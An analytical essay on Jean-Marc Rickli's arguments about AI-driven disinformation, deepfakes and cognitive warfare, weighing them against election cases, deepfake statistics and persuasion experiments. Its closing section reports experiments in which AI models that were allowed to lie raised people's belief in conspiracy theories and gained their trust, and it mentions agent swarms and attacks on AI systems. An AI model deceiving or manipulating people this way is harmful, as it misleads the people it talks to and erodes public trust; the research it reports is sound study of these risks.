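# Jean-Marc Rickli on AI-enabled disinformation, deepfakes and cognitive warfare

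## Rickli's argument that AI makes the human mind a battlefield

Jean-Marc Rickli, a Swiss scholar of international security, argues that artificial intelligence has made it cheap to manipulate whole populations person by person, so that the human mind is becoming a battlefield. He heads Global and Emerging Risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that offers training, research and policy advice. He told the journalist Sievers (2025), in *Keynote speech by Jean-Marc Rickli on artificial intelligence*, that he studied mechanical engineering, physics and mathematics and also took a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He taught at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and then for King's College London in Qatar. At the GCSP he founded the Polymath Initiative, which teaches scientists about global governance so that they can explain their discoveries to policymakers.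 According to his profile at the Geneva Graduate Institute, he also represents the GCSP in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

Several terms in his argument are easily confused. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, and it becomes misinformation when people pass it on without realising it is false or misleading. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Subversion means covertly exploiting weaknesses in a society's institutions and debates to turn them against that society. The traditional subversive is a spy who gains influence inside a ministry or party and uses it for a foreign sponsor.

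Information warfare is the struggle to control the flow of information, while cognitive warfare concerns what happens after people receive it. In *Peace of Mind*, a policy brief for the GCSP, Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser (2023) define cognitive warfare as any subversion operation that targets how individuals or populations understand and decide, for strategic ends. They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on a definition. T.C. Hung and T.W. Hung, whose work on Chinese operations against Taiwan they quote, reserve the term for operations that use weaponised neuroscience. Rickli and his colleagues' definition is broader and includes the Russian troll accounts of the 2016 US election, which did not use neuroscience. The brief uses both definitions, although cognitive warfare is already common under the broad one and lies mostly in the future under the narrow one.

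The idea is older than Rickli's argument. In 2020 François du Cluzel, a French researcher working with NATO, described the mind as a new domain of war, alongside land, sea, air, outer space and cyberspace. Armed forces have since taken up the idea. The Swiss parliament voted in 2024 to add the cognitive domain to the army's mission, and in November 2026 *Guerra cognitiva, il nuovo rapporto Nato sulle minacce alla capacità decisionale* (Bentivoglio, 2026) reported on a study of cognitive warfare by NATO's Chief Scientist. An essayist in *Ethik und Militär* points out that attempts to sway an enemy's public are as old as war. Rickli agrees that disinformation is old, and offers the Trojan horse as an example, but he thinks its scale has changed, along with how precisely an attacker can target it.

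### Four limits on subversion, and how AI loosens them

Rickli and colleagues take much of their account of subversion from Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zürich, and list four things that have limited subversion: resources, coordination, scope and granularity. A state needs resources to prepare agents and get them inside the adversary's institutions. It also has to coordinate the many different activities that make up a campaign to wear down a society over years. They use "scope" to mean the size of the audience, which has to be large if the aim is to shift national opinion. Granularity is how closely an operation fits the way particular people think and the weaknesses of particular groups, which matters because manipulation works on individual minds.

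Subversion used to require a trade-off between scope and granularity. A spy could work closely on one minister and a radio station could reach millions crudely, but nobody could do both at once. Effective subversion was therefore limited to powerful states, and even they usually achieved little. Rickli and colleagues cite Russia's long campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation in Ukraine, which did not meet Moscow's strategic goals.

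They expect AI to loosen all four limits. An operation needs fewer resources because automated content replaces paid labour and people's online activity supplies data that an intelligence service once had to gather. Software that runs networks of fake accounts takes over much of the coordination. Profiling algorithms can sort an entire population and adjust the approach to each person's behaviour, which gives an attacker both scope and granularity. Their most specific prediction is that a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could collect data about a person while conversing with them, work out which topics, methods and times of day leave that person most open to influence, and revise the estimate as the conversation went on.

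Automated text and mass profiling already existed when they wrote, but they present the chatbot that learns when a person is vulnerable as a possibility, citing an opinion piece in the *New York Times* and an article in *The Atlantic*, both from early 2023. A larger gap is that the four limits cover what an attacker can deliver and to whom, but not how the audience responds, so an attacker could overcome all four and still change few minds. By their own definition, the audience's response is what separates cognitive warfare from information warfare.

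In Rickli's account, technology helps the attacker both directly and indirectly. The indirect help comes from ordinary life. As people move work, friendship and entertainment online, strangers can reach them more easily and they leave increasingly detailed records of what they do, though none of this had to be built for war. Rickli returned to the point in *Guerre cognitive*, an episode of the Deftech Podcast. According to armasuisse's *Deftech*, the episode is part of a series on cognitive threats that the Swiss defence procurement agency produces for its technology forecasting programme. He argued that devices and services people adopt for play, treatment or talking to friends still amount to an infrastructure of direct access to body and brain, and that daily use dulls the critical sense that might have made people wary.

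The direct route consists of tools for the operation itself, such as those that coordinate bot networks, profile behaviour or generate content. Rickli and colleagues also include "emotional AI" that adapts to the target's mood, and brain-computer interfaces that cause false perceptions. Their list includes both bot software that anyone could obtain in 2023 and brain devices that no army is known to have used on an enemy population.

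### What brain and emotion data would add

Rickli expects wearable devices, and eventually brain sensors, to add data on a person's state to the record of behaviour left by clicks and posts, and so to show when an attempt to influence that person would work best. He told Sievers that social media, smartwatches and similar products together already make it possible to collect massive amounts of data on emotional states, and that whoever knows an emotional state can more easily control, amplify or trigger it. A propagandist who could watch pulse or brain activity change would also know within seconds whether a message had affected its target, whereas earlier propagandists had to wait for an opinion poll.

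Current neurotechnology can do much less. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through the scalp. Rickli and his GCSP colleague Tobias Knappe note in *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025) that consumers can increasingly buy EEG headsets. Functional magnetic resonance imaging gives a far more detailed picture, but the subject has to lie still inside a scanner. Implanted interfaces can stimulate the brain as well as record from it, but they require surgery. In research trials, they have produced flashes of light or a sense of touch in volunteers. None of these technologies lets a foreign state read or steer the thoughts of people who wear no device and have no implant.

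*Peace of Mind* does not clearly separate what is possible now from what is forecast. Rickli and colleagues write that monitoring devices and interfaces allow an attacker to record a target's neural processes and even influence thought patterns directly, citing an earlier paper by Rickli and Mantellassi on metaverses. By 2025 Rickli was more careful about tense, telling Sievers that it *will* be increasingly possible to move from information to cognitive warfare as new kinds of data accumulate. Even the smartwatch case requires an attacker to infer an emotion from pulse and movement, then use that knowledge to steer the emotion. He gave no example of anyone taking the second step in a real operation.

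### Deniability, first use and the advantage of the attacker

Rickli and colleagues argue that cheap, well-targeted manipulation has several consequences for relations between states. People whose beliefs have been changed act as free agents, so the sponsor can disown what they do, and in a democracy free-speech law may even protect them. The manipulation is hard to detect for the same reason. A government that can never rule out that it is under attack has a motive to act first, and the absence of agreed rules makes doing so less risky.

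They then bring in offence-defence theory, whose proponents hold that conflict becomes more likely when technology favours the attacker. Attacks that are hard for the victim to notice or trace seem to give the attacker that advantage. Fear of falling behind would draw states into arms races in AI and neurotechnology and make them slow to regulate either. Open societies would suffer most. Rickli said on the Deftech Podcast that authoritarian states can reach the citizens of democracies far more easily than democracies can reach theirs.

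Deniability is the strongest part of this argument. The pressure to strike first is weaker than it seems, because a first strike usually depends on disarming the opponent. Destroying enemy missiles on the ground leaves fewer to be fired in reply, but a disinformation campaign doesn't reduce the victim's ability to retaliate. Rickli and colleagues also concede that the effectiveness of cognitive operations is difficult to quantify, which they think tempts attackers further because vague harm invites little reprisal. But an attacker who cannot measure the effect also cannot tell whether the operation worked, which makes such operations a poor basis for a strategy.

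A model that Rickli presented on the podcast partly fills the gap about disarming the opponent. He summarised a recent article by researchers with ties to the Chinese army, whom he did not name, who divide "cognitive confrontation" into four stages:

1. *Information disturbance.* State media or other recognised outlets put out a narrative that fixes the boundaries of the debate. Rickli compares this with reflexive control, the Russian doctrine of leading opponents to serve Russia's interests while they believe that the decision is their own.
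2. *Discursive competition.* The attacker aims at what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast, intuitive and emotional, because the slower and more rational System 2 takes time to correct it. Messages feed old prejudices and create new ones until people settle into an information bubble.
3. *Public opinion blackout.* The attacker uses sentiment analysis to map who in the population leans towards view A and who towards view B, then sends out information in mass through social networks. Rickli likens this to a swarm and describes the result as chaos.
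4. *Prevention of a response.* The attacker disables the victim's communications and digital systems so that the victim cannot hit back.

Rickli calls the blackout completely new. In older psychological warfare, attackers sent out messages and hoped that part of the population would respond, whereas an attacker can now pick individuals, learn how they function and send each of them what will draw the desired reaction. But he describes two different achievements, creating chaos and moving people in a chosen direction. Creating chaos requires only a large volume of messages and a rough knowledge of existing quarrels. Moving people in a chosen direction requires an accurate idea of how they will react, and the model leaves out how the attacker gets from one to the other. The final stage would disarm the victim, but through an ordinary cyberattack that doesn't manipulate minds. The article is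 evidence of what some Chinese military thinkers want to do, but it cannot establish that anyone has carried out the full sequence.

### From surrogate fighters to AI agents

In the 2019 book *Surrogate Warfare*, Rickli and Andreas Krieg focused on who does the fighting. States gain deniability by handing the burdens of war to substitutes, and Krieg and Rickli argued that these substitutes increasingly include technology. Rickli told Sievers they meant that war had gained new actors, not that humans had become irrelevant. In 2023, with Mantellassi and Glasser, he shifted his focus from the fighter to the target, which was now the mind.

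At the launch of the 2025 Geneva Policy Outlook, a collection of essays on multilateral diplomacy, Rickli warned that "Weapons of Mass Disinformation" were eroding trust in democracy, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Reinventing Multilateralism* (2025). The Outlook also included an article called *Dealing with the New WMDs*, with the same phrase in its subtitle. In October 2025, Rickli and Knappe developed the comparison for the GCSP. They argued that information has always served as a weapon, but that technology has so reduced the cost of subverting populations that its misuse should count as a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

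The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is politically useful, since treaties cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and Rickli wants international rules on subversion, but it is weak as analysis. Rickli and Knappe base it on low cost, yet weapons of mass destruction are distinguished by how many people one of them can kill, and some are extremely expensive. Maschmeyer has drawn the relevant contrast in another setting: a weapon's destructive capacity follows from physics, can be calculated in advance, and remains lethal whether or not the victim knows the weapon is coming. Disinformation has none of these properties, and the same false story may convince one public, fail to interest another and backfire on its sponsor in a third.

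*How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition* (2026), by Rickli and Knappe, examines AI agents, programs that perceive their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step instruction. Earlier generative AI let an attacker personalise disinformation. Rickli and Knappe argue that groups of agents could run an influence operation from end to end once someone has set the goal, and could fabricate the appearance of a consensus. They add a second target, the AI systems people rely on for information. The paper thus connects two ideas from Rickli's earlier work, the surrogate (2019) and cognitive warfare (2023), by treating AI as a surrogate that fights in a cognitive war. Its wording is more tentative than that of the earlier work. Rickli and Knappe write that human cognition "could emerge" as a central target of conflict, whereas Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser had written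 that cognitive warfare *will* speed up the use of subversion.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma

The most serious theoretical objection comes from Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma*, which *Peace of Mind* cites repeatedly. Maschmeyer sought to explain why cyber operations keep disappointing those who expect them to transform conflict. He identified three variables, which are speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the exploited system and the resulting effects. Because secrecy and reliance on somebody else's system take effort to maintain, a gain in one variable tends to cause losses in the other two. An attacker who moves quickly, for instance, usually gets weaker effects and less control over them. Maschmeyer tested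 the theory on five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and concluded that subversion offers limited strategic value at best.

Rickli and colleagues borrow Maschmeyer's definition of subversion and cite him for their four limits, but they leave out the trade-off he describes, in which an attacker who increases the scale of an operation has less control over it. They instead treat the limits as separate, so that technology can raise each one without affecting the others.

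Maschmeyer thinks that a theory of hacking applies to minds. In a summary for Lawfare, he lists flaws in human psychology among the weak points that traditional subversion exploits. Learning how a target works takes time, whether it is a computer or a community. In a review of his later book, Ewbank (2025) describes how Maschmeyer follows the trilemma from Cold War covert action into cyber conflict and finds that cyber operations face even tighter constraints than the older methods.

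The cyber-conflict scholar Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of limited utility ignores several key factors, including attacks by one actor on many targets and the rise of AI. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that new technology may change the weight of each trade-off but is unlikely to abolish the trade-offs, because they come from the mechanism of secret exploitation. He added that the risk of losing control grows with scale. His answer was also a forecast, made months before ChatGPT appeared.

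Cheap text and video let an attacker reach more people for the same money, but cost is not one of the variables in Maschmeyer's trade-off. Cheap content also shortens production, which is one part of speed, but it does little for control. People still mock automated messages, misread them or use them for their own purposes, and sending more of them makes discovery more likely. Personal profiling is more likely to change the trade-off itself, because it could help an attacker find weak points faster and, with reliable feedback, learn which messages work. This is the strongest case for Rickli's position, but it depends on data and measurement that he mostly expects in the future.

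Two further points support Rickli. First, a hacking operation ends when the victim discovers it and patches the flaw, but an influence campaign works in public and hides only its sponsor. If software can replace a banned account at almost no cost, the attacker can be careless about secrecy, and Maschmeyer's constraints come from the effort of keeping secrets. Second, a writer in War on the Rocks blames US Cyber Command's slowness on habits inherited from an intelligence agency, not on the technology, which suggests that some of the delay is a choice.

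An attacker may also not want much control. As Bentivoglio sums up the thinking behind the NATO study, an attacker need not convince a society of an alternative story if uncertainty, mistrust and polarisation are enough to make reliable information hard to recognise. Confusion is a modest goal that can be achieved by imprecise means. Maschmeyer asks what strategic purpose mayhem would serve in Healey's scenario of an attack on the whole internet, and the same question applies here. Confusion can be useful in wartime because a disoriented commander makes bad decisions, but in peacetime a neighbouring country with more internal quarrels does not automatically hand over territory or drop an alliance.

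### The forecast of a shift away from force

In *Peace of Mind*, Rickli and colleagues expect means of influence to move gradually from physical force alone towards subversion. They suggest that targeted, automated cognitive operations may achieve political ends much more effectively than force or the threat of it. Two years later, Sievers asked Rickli whether physical conflicts such as wars would increasingly take place in cyberspace. "I don't think so," he replied. He described Ukraine as a classic war of physical attrition like the First World War, except that the digital and physical worlds are merging, with digital data helping to find people whom drones or missiles then kill.

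The two statements are partly compatible. The forecast described a gradual change and concerned influence in general, and Rickli and colleagues note that cognitive operations can come before, during and after physical attack. They were also considering rivalry between great powers, which mostly avoid fighting each other directly. Even so, the war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with the claim that subversion can replace force. Russia had years of access to Ukrainian networks and audiences, failed to achieve its goals, and then invaded. Maschmeyer's theory fits that sequence better. He expects subversion to be most useful in long, low-stakes competition and to lose its appeal as goals become more important and urgent.

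## Deepfakes and election interference in the cases Rickli cites

Much of Rickli's argument concerns the future, but he supports it with past events. *Does the UN need a watchdog to fight deepfakes* (Rickli, 2023) opens with two examples from the war in Ukraine, a fake surrender by Volodymyr Zelenskyy and a fake emergency address by Vladimir Putin.

In mid-March 2022, hackers posted a deepfake of Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to lay down their arms to a Ukrainian news website. They also changed the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24 to carry a similar message. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, describe the fake as poor. Zelenskyy quickly debunked it, and his government had been warning since before the invasion that Russia might release such a video. News outlets blamed the Russian government for the hack, but Twomey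 and colleagues know of no significant evidence for that. Neither they nor Rickli mention any soldier obeying the message.

Rickli calls the video the first known deepfake in warfare, which is true only of fakes meant to deceive. Earlier that month, someone had posted on Reddit a deepfake of Putin announcing peace and said it was fake.

On 5 June 2023, hacked Russian radio and television channels carried a speech in which Putin seemed to declare martial law and mobilisation in the regions bordering Ukraine. Rickli writes that the fake was so convincing that officials in the Belgorod region had to warn residents about it. The warning is weak evidence that the fake was convincing, because officials have to deny a false mobilisation order broadcast on channels people normally rely on, however crude the forgery. Rickli doesn't explain how anyone established that AI had produced the speech or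 estimate how many listeners believed it.

AI's role in such incidents can be uncertain. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna reported that a deepfake of Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, had fooled them on a video call. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, and Twomey and colleagues think the pair probably used clips from an old interview or lip-syncing software. In the two broadcasts, hacking mattered at least as much as AI, because the hacked channels provided both the audience and the appearance of authority.

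### How people make deepfakes

Rickli also reports that observers had found almost 15,000 deepfake videos online within two years of the first ones, and that 96 per cent were pornographic. The figures come from Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, a survey by the Amsterdam detection-software company Deeptrace. They counted 14,678 videos, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Nearly all the women in the videos they analysed from pornographic sites were actresses or musicians.

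Rickli reports the finding correctly, but it has little to do with cognitive warfare. This kind of deepfake harms a woman even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the harm doesn't depend on changing what anyone believes.

Rickli traces the technology to generative adversarial networks, invented in 2014. One neural network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The face-swapping program behind the first Reddit videos instead learned to reduce pictures of two people to a compact description of pose and expression, and to rebuild each person's face from that description. To swap faces, it reduced a picture of one person to this description and rebuilt the other person's face from it.

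Making a deepfake took some effort in 2019. One online service that Ajder and colleagues examined needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, and many of the downloadable programs required coding skills and a powerful graphics processor. Most video generators now start from random noise and remove it step by step until the clip fits the request. A deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) attributes much of the recent gain in realism to models designed to keep the picture consistent over time. Researchers at the security company McAfee tested 17 tools for *The State of the Scamiverse* (2025). With $5 and ten minutes of preparation, they made live avatars that looked like Keanu Reeves and Tom Cruise.

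Ajder and colleagues found custom videos on sale for as little as $2.99, and the price has hardly changed since. But making a deepfake now takes much less time, skill and source material. This helps a fraudster imitating somebody's daughter more than a propagandist imitating a president, because there has always been plenty of footage of presidents.

### Russia's campaign in the 2016 US election

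Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. It encouraged Black and Hispanic voters to boycott or mistrust the election and tried to energise the far right. In *Peace of Mind*, Rickli and colleagues present this as one of the most prominent examples of the impact of cognitive operations. They cite more than 263.5 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram, at least 50,000 bot accounts, and over 3,000 fake accounts that posted regularly on Twitter. The campaign predated today's generative AI.

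An engagement is an action such as a like, comment or share, and one person can account for hundreds. The total therefore does not measure how many people engaged or whether anyone changed their mind.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues looked for such changes directly in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched the answers to the posts that appeared in each person's feed. This let them compare each person's views in April with their views just before the election and with how they voted.

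The Russian accounts reached many people, but most of them only rarely. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post, but 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and 10 per cent for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

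Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight policy issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their voting. Their central estimate is that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is close to Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the study does not rule out an effect that large among Twitter users. However, only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, and Hillary Clinton would have needed several states, not just Wisconsin, to win the election.

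The study is observational, so it cannot establish cause, and it covers only Twitter, whereas the 263.5 million engagements took place on Facebook and Instagram. It also leaves out the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party emails. It is still much better evidence about impact than a count of accounts or likes, but Rickli and colleagues do not cite it in their brief, which they published seven months later.

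### Romania and Moldova

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The constitutional court annulled the result on 6 December. Rickli and Knappe open their 2025 GCSP article with this case. They write that "artificial accounts and content" on TikTok and other platforms had reportedly driven Georgescu's rise, and that most of this material came from actors linked to Russia. The Russian government denies involvement.

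"Artificial" is ambiguous here, because a person can run a fake account and use it to share a video that someone else filmed without AI. The intelligence files that Romania declassified before the ruling described coordinated TikTok accounts, payments to influencers, and TikTok's failure to label Georgescu's videos as election material. A recommendation algorithm can push a popular video to millions of people whether or not AI made it. None of these methods requires generative AI, and Rickli and Knappe do not identify any AI-made video or text that helped Georgescu.

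They also do not say how many votes the operation changed. Earlier in 2024, an essayist in Ethik und Militär complained that commentators on an election in Slovakia treated proof of Russian effort as proof of Russian success. Romania's new election gives a rough check on the operation's effect. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, and in May 2025 the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat the nationalist George Simion, who still won about 46 per cent. Nationalist candidates evidently had a large following that did not depend on Georgescu's TikTok network, though the network may have helped make him the candidate who benefited from that support.

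The annulment is still the most serious consequence in any of these cases. Eady and colleagues pointed out that foreign campaigns may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction, even if they persuade few voters. Romania fits that description, because a court cancelled a national election although no one had measured how much the interference changed the vote. This supports Rickli's view that such operations can destabilise a democracy, but the damage came from the court's response and did not require precise control over individual minds.

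AI had a more definite role in Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Rickli and Knappe say that the country suffered similar interference, and link to an OpenMinds report on AI-driven bots that Russia used on Telegram. President Maia Sandu's pro-European party may have lost some votes because of the bots, but it kept its majority.

### What campaigns themselves make with AI

Domestic politicians use the same tools. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025, and ran them through AI detectors. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents.

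Gueorguieva and colleagues measured how much AI-generated material was produced, so their results do not show whether it won votes. Their total includes routine uses, such as a candidate asking a chatbot to draft a page about road repairs, as well as deceptive ones, such as forging a rival's voice. They think researchers have neglected routine use because deceptive deepfakes get so much attention. They also cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI generated about 12 per cent of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election. From earlier research, they conclude that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media generally than to change how voters see a particular candidate.

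### Doubt about genuine footage

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that people caught on camera gain when the public knows about deepfakes. People who know that video can be forged may doubt genuine footage, so a politician can more plausibly dismiss a real video as fake.

Twomey and colleagues found direct evidence of this doubt in 1,231 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Putin, Zelenskyy or Ukraine. Users called real media fake in 60 cases and correctly exposed a deepfake in only 11. In one genuine clip, a video glitch made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone, and users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In another 85 cases, fear of deepfakes had undermined users' trust in footage from the war.

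These numbers do not measure how common such doubt was among the public, because Twomey and colleagues searched for the word "deepfake" and so missed anyone who watched real footage and believed it without comment. But the tweets show that people mistake real footage for deepfakes outside the laboratory, and that in this discussion they did so more often than they correctly spotted a deepfake. Twomey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teaching people about deepfakes made them better at spotting fakes but 9 per cent worse at recognising real media.

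It is less clear whether politicians gain from the doubt. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo disappeared from public life for months in 2018, and the government then released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked strange, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Ajder and colleagues, who advised on the case, report that forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation. The government said Bongo had had a stroke. The false accusation hurt Bongo, and it caught on because his long absence had already made people suspicious.

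Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the politicians' side of the theory in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When participants read about a scandal, a politician who called the story false kept more support than one who did not deny it. When they saw the scandal on video, the denial mostly failed. The experiments therefore found a liar's dividend, but it was weakest for video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes threaten most. That may change if people start seeing realistic fakes every day.

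### Where the headline counts come from

In their 2025 article, Rickli and Knappe write that deepfake content rose tenfold worldwide "over the past year", and that the average person encounters more than ten online scams a day, including about three deepfake videos. They link to McAfee, which sells scam protection. McAfee's tenfold figure matches the one in Sumsub's *Global Deepfake Incidents Surge Tenfold from 2022 to 2023*, as does its 1,740 per cent rise for North America. Sumsub sells identity checks and had counted the deepfakes people used to try to pass them, 88 per cent of which involved cryptocurrency businesses. The tenfold figure therefore measures attempted fraud, and the increase was about two years old when Rickli and Knappe presented it as recent. OCCRP's *Identity Fraud in Africa Rises Sharply, Deepfakes Lead* summarises a later fraud report that put the growth from 2023 to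 2024 at fourfold.

The figure of three videos a day comes from a December 2024 survey of 5,000 adults. It is the American respondents' own estimate, not a worldwide figure. Respondents could not count fakes that had fooled them, and they may have counted real videos they mistook for fakes, an error Twomey and colleagues observed. The videos were not all scams, and most Americans in the survey put the share of scams between a quarter and three-quarters.

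Other totals have similar problems. Fortune's contributor cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online grew from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". But a sixteenfold rise over two years averages 300 per cent growth a year.

By 2026 Rickli and Knappe were citing figures for text, namely that AI generates an estimated half of newly published articles and that synthetic content appears on up to 74 per cent of new webpages. The 74 per cent figure comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025), written for Ahrefs, a marketing software company that was about to launch its own AI detector. Ahrefs tested 900,000 new English-language pages, and any page on which the detector found some AI text counted towards the figure. It classed only 2.5 per cent of pages as purely AI-written.

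The estimate for articles is more solid. It matches *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study in which the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles through three detectors. Graphite also tested the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT's release, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent. It classified 49.9 per cent of articles from early 2026 as mainly AI-generated, a share that had barely changed for a year.

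Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), which comes from outside the marketing industry, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but Pew could date few pages, because only 10 to 15 per cent carry a publication date in their code. In Pew's samples from earlier in 2026, the rate was about 1 per cent on US government and university sites.

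These studies measure who or what wrote a text, not whether it is true. Companies publish much of this material to attract customers through search engines. Graphite found that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and it suspects they get fewer readers than human-written ones.

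## What experiments show about AI persuasion, AI swarms and poisoned models

In their 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Rickli and Knappe claim that AI can tailor disinformation to each person and that AI swarms (groups of agents working towards one goal) could run whole campaigns. They also claim that attackers can target "machine cognition", the processes in AI systems that resemble perception, inference and reasoning. For the claim about swarms, they cite a simulation that the University of Southern California (USC) announced in March 2026. Researchers have tested parts of all three claims under controlled conditions, and the claim about tailored disinformation has by far the most evidence.

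### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Rickli first drew the idea of mass persuasion by chatbot from a medical study. In 2023 he cited Ayers and colleagues, who found that AI-generated written answers to patients' questions were rated higher than physicians' answers for quality and empathy. He took this as a warning of large-scale subversion campaigns and suggested that tools such as ChatGPT could soon count as "weapons of mass deception". But Ayers and colleagues did not measure whether the answers changed anybody's beliefs, and a patient who asks for advice is already willing to listen, unlike a voter who disagrees.

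Later experiments support his conclusion better than that study did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

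AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, all semifinalists or better at major international competitions, had also chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
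| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

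The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The claims did not have to be true, and participants who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

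Empathy, the quality that alarmed Rickli, seems to matter less. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Tailoring matters more to Rickli's argument, because he expects AI to combine a mass audience with a close fit to each person. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI-generated arguments against participants' views, some of them customised to the person's traits and beliefs. Every version changed attitudes, but the customised messages did little better than a generic one. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) puts the average shift at roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. An attacker might do better with years of behavioural data, or a system that learned from each reaction, than with a short profile. For now, the experiments suggest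 that a propagandist would gain more from a chatbot that makes many claims than from one that tailors them closely to each person.

### Lies, loyalties and lasting effects

Hackenburg and colleagues studied arguments about policy, which need not be deceptive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had debunked the theory.

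In the same experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused the task. When a model did promote a conspiracy theory, a later correction reversed the effect. Debunking conversations also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading conversations had little effect on them. The findings about corrections and posts are more reassuring than those about accuracy instructions and refusals, because an attacker can choose a model without such safeguards.

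Political loyalties also shift less than opinions on a single policy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which American voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

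Cognitive warfare aims at decisions as well as opinions, so it matters whether persuasion changes what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while talking to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most, so an attacker could change people's opinions without getting them to protest or vote as intended.

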